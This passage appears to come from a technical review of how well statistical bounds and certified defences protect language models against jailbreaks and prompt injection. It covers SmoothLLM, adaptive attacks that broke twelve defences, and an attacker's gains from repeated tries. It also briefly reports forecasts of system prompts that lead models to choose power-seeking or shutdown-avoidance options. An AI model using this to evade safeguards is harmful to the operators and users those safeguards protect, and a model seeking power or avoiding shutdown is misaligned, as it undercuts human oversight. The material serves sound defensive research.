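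Success at mathematical problems follows a similar curve, and *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines the cause. For any single request, the chance that every try fails shrinks exponentially. The average over many requests shrinks more slowly, because the easy requests succeed first, leaving the hard ones. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes this averaging as a well-established source of power laws, but finds that jailbreak success doesn't follow a clean one. It also finds that the exponential growth other researchers had reported at large N could be an effect of small datasets. With 159 requests, the end of the curve depends on a few of the hardest, so it is a weak basis for predicting success at a million tries.

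### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

If a model passes a thousand randomly sampled tests, we can be 99.9% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.7%. That bound is little help to a company whose model answers millions of queries a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. For each query, they measure the *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's random output shows the unwanted behaviour. This shows how close each passing test came to failing, much as a classifier's margin does.

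They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. Extreme value theory predicts a line like this for many distributions. If one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 1%, the line predicts that one in 10,000 will have a p of at least 4.6% and one in 100,000 will have a p of at least 13%.

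To test the method, they used a language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for much larger sets. For comparison, they fitted a simple log-normal distribution to all the scores. The table shows both methods' average logarithmic errors, converted into factors.

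| Quantity forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p in 10,000 to 90,000 queries | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries with p above a threshold | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so a minority of very large errors must account for much of the average error. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other harmful answers. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, its forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

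The queries were adversarial in that they all sought dangerous information, but they weren't adapted to the model's answers. The small and large sets also came from the same generator. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adjust their queries and that their study didn't cover such shifts. An attacker may use a kind of prompt that the generator would almost never write, and the ten highest scores provide no information about such prompts.

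The tail fit resembles the extreme-value correction in PT-LiRPA, which can badly underestimate a neuron's maximum. The evidence for these forecasts is better, because Jones and colleagues compared them with tens of thousands of further queries. The forecasts are still estimates with no proven error bound.

### Bounds for one prompt and for many

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's random output for one fixed prompt is harmful. The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound from sampled outputs. If none of the samples is harmful, the lower bound is zero, even when rare harmful outputs exist.

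Searching the tree of possible answers gives a better lower bound on the probability of harm. Each answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the total for the harmful answers found can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses most of them. Because it can miss harmful answers, the search can't prove that a prompt is safe. To find harmful answers faster, it favours tokens that push the model's internal state in a direction associated with harmful output. Suppose it finds two, with probabilities of two and three in a million. The prompt's harm probability is then at least five in a million, and an attacker who sends it 200,000 times has at least a 63% chance of success.

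*BEAVER* (2025) moves from single prompts to a distribution of prompts. It samples 300 prompts per task, calculates bounds on each prompt's risk that hold with certainty, and labels each prompt as risky or not. The Clopper–Pearson method then gives a lower bound on the share of risky prompts in the distribution. Its upper bound covers only the prompts that BEAVER would label as risky, and BEAVER may miss some. The distribution is meant to include jailbreaks, but an attacker can use prompts that are rare in it. If one kind of jailbreak makes up 0.1% of the distribution, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no example of it.

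*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) puts an upper bound on the failures of a filter that uses a language model to judge whether a prompt is an attack. The bound comes from sampling labelled attacks and counting how many the filter misses. If the filter was fixed in advance and misses none, this is the same as the 688-draw rule. The bound assumes that the sampled attacks are independent draws from the distribution the filter will face. That may be reasonable for people who copy known jailbreaks, but it fails when an attacker studies the filter and writes a new jailbreak.

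### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts voting over noisy copies of an image to work on text prompts. It makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a fixed share of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless, and the system returns an answer from the majority.

SmoothLLM works against GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request, because these strings often stop working after small changes. Without a defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% to Llama 2, two models from 2023. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1%. It was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewords the request. PAIR's success rate fell by only half on Vicuna and GPT-4, although it fell by a factor of 29 on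 GPT-3.5. Altering the prompts also made ordinary answers worse. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a common-sense test fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the added string is *k-unstable*, meaning that the attack fails if k or more of the string's characters change and otherwise succeeds. One can then calculate α, the probability that an altered copy gets a harmless answer, by counting how often random changes hit the string at least k times. The probability that SmoothLLM blocks the attack is

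Σ (t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t).

With ten copies, this probability is 99.99% if α is 90%, but only 37% if α is 40%. With 100 copies, the second figure would fall to about 3%, because harmful answers would nearly always be in the majority.

SmoothLLM's guarantee depends on a property of the attack, unlike Cohen and colleagues' image certificate. Since the attacker chooses the attack, they can look for a string or wording that still works after random changes. Robey and colleagues tried something similar by optimising attacks against a differentiable approximation of SmoothLLM. These attacks were no stronger than ordinary ones but, as with image defences, the result shows only that this particular adaptation failed.

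Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. The attack success rate declined gradually as more characters changed, instead of dropping to zero. For one kind of alteration on Llama 2, they fitted the curve 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, where k is the number of characters changed. The curve levels off at 1.3%. Under their weaker assumption, *(k, ε)-instability*, an attack succeeds with probability at most ε when at least k characters of the string change. The fitted curve satisfies this with k = 6 and ε = 5%.

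However, the definition applies to each attack string separately, while the fitted curve is an average over many strings. An average of 5% could mean that every string survives 5% of alterations, so voting would block nearly all of them. It could also mean that 5% of the strings survive every alteration, so voting would never block those. An attacker who can test strings would keep the ones that survive.

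Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker can't see the random changes or adapt to them within one use of SmoothLLM, but they don't discuss repeated use. In their worked example, an organisation wants SmoothLLM to block an attack with a probability of at least 95%. If the probability is exactly 95% and SmoothLLM draws new random changes each time, an attacker who sends the same prompt 14 times is more likely than not to succeed at least once. With 100 submissions, the chance rises to 99.4%.

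### Certificates that cover a few tokens

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives a guarantee that doesn't assume that attacks are fragile. The guarantee applies to a detector that labels prompts as harmful, not to the model's answers. One version hides each token of the prompt with probability 10%, repeats this many times, and measures how often the detector flags the result.

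Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. The partly hidden versions of the original and changed prompts look the same only if all d tokens are hidden, which has probability 0.1^d. So if the detector flags a share p of the partly hidden versions of the original prompt, it must flag at least p − (1 − 0.1^d) of the partly hidden versions of the changed prompt.

Even if the detector flags all of a million sampled versions, the guaranteed share of flagged versions is only about one in 10,000 for four changed tokens and about five in a million for five. To certify anything at these distances, the filter has to block a prompt when the detector flags even a tiny share of its versions. Chen and colleagues set this threshold at 4.6 in 100,000, so a deployed filter would need to examine tens of thousands of versions of each prompt. Raising the threshold to 10% reduced the certified distance to zero in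 their tests.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified distance was 2.0 tokens. The same method certified an average of 3.8 characters for SmoothLLM's character changes. The attacks in the same study added 20 tokens. A separate test with a smaller model applied heavier noise only to the later part of a padded prompt and certified about 6.4 changed tokens there. That figure does not cover an added string of arbitrary length.

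Better mathematics could increase these distances only to a limited extent. Chen and colleagues annotated these short requests and found that changing about three tokens is enough, on average, to remove the harmful meaning. A detector certified beyond that distance would have to flag some harmless prompts as harmful. Counting changed tokens is also a poor way to limit an attacker, who can paraphrase the entire request.

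### What happens when attackers adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and *prompt injections*, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Most of these defences were originally published with near-zero attack success rates, measured using fixed collections of known attacks or general-purpose searches not adapted to the defence.

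Nasr and colleagues adapted existing search methods to each defence and ran them with plenty of computing power. They checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out any that had only fooled the scoring system.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
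| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

On a benchmark of fixed attacks, the success rate had been as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. These rates may be accurate for the attacks in that benchmark. But a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 96% requires a density ratio M of at least 48 between the new attacks and the old ones, and a tester cannot know M in advance.

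More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition, in which participants try to break a system so its developers can learn from it. Together, they succeeded in every scenario of a selected subset, compared with 69% for automated search.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test SmoothLLM, and they don't attribute a formal guarantee to any of the twelve defences they did test. Their results therefore refute claims based on tests, not certificates. They also studied whether each defence could be broken, not how much time or money that would take, so a defence that failed may still deter an attacker with little of either.

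Chen and colleagues measured how much adapting an attack matters, using Llama 3 with a filter that rejects improbable text. An attack optimised against the model alone succeeded 8% of the time. Optimising against the model and filter together raised this to 88% with the same number of steps, and to 99.3% with five times as many.

Under the same attack, the models protected by SmoothLLM still refused 62% to 68% of harmful requests. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the random changes may only have disrupted the attack's search, as they did with the randomised image defences in the first section. The score was also based on matching answers against a list of refusal phrases, a crude way to recognise a safe answer.

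Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released newer ones. The percentages therefore don't estimate results for current systems, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts still applies.

### Where sampled bounds help

Most people who use a language model aren't attacking it, and their past queries can be a good guide to future ones. Jones and colleagues also studied this kind of use, with 100,000 *system prompts*, the instructions a developer gives a model. The prompts covered work such as sales and medicine. They forecast how many of these prompts would lead the model to choose an action such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown when answering multiple-choice questions. On test sets where no prompt had led to such a choice, the forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal method. The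 assumption that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution is much easier to accept here because no attacker was involved.

In ordinary use, a failure rate is useful for planning because queries are repeated many times. A service with a million daily queries and a failure rate of one in a million would have about one failure a day, and the company can decide whether it has the staff to find and handle them. It would learn almost nothing about such a rate from a test of 1,000 queries with no failures.

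Sampling also lets a tester rank systems by giving them the same random prompts. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose which of two models would find the more effective harmful query for a given budget. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% when the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. A ranking based on known attacks is useful against people who copy those attacks, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers. But such a ranking may not predict which system will hold out longest against an attacker who adapts.

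An operator can also keep sampling after deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among real queries and using it to forecast how much longer the risk will stay low. The sample would then include new kinds of attack, but only after someone had tried them.
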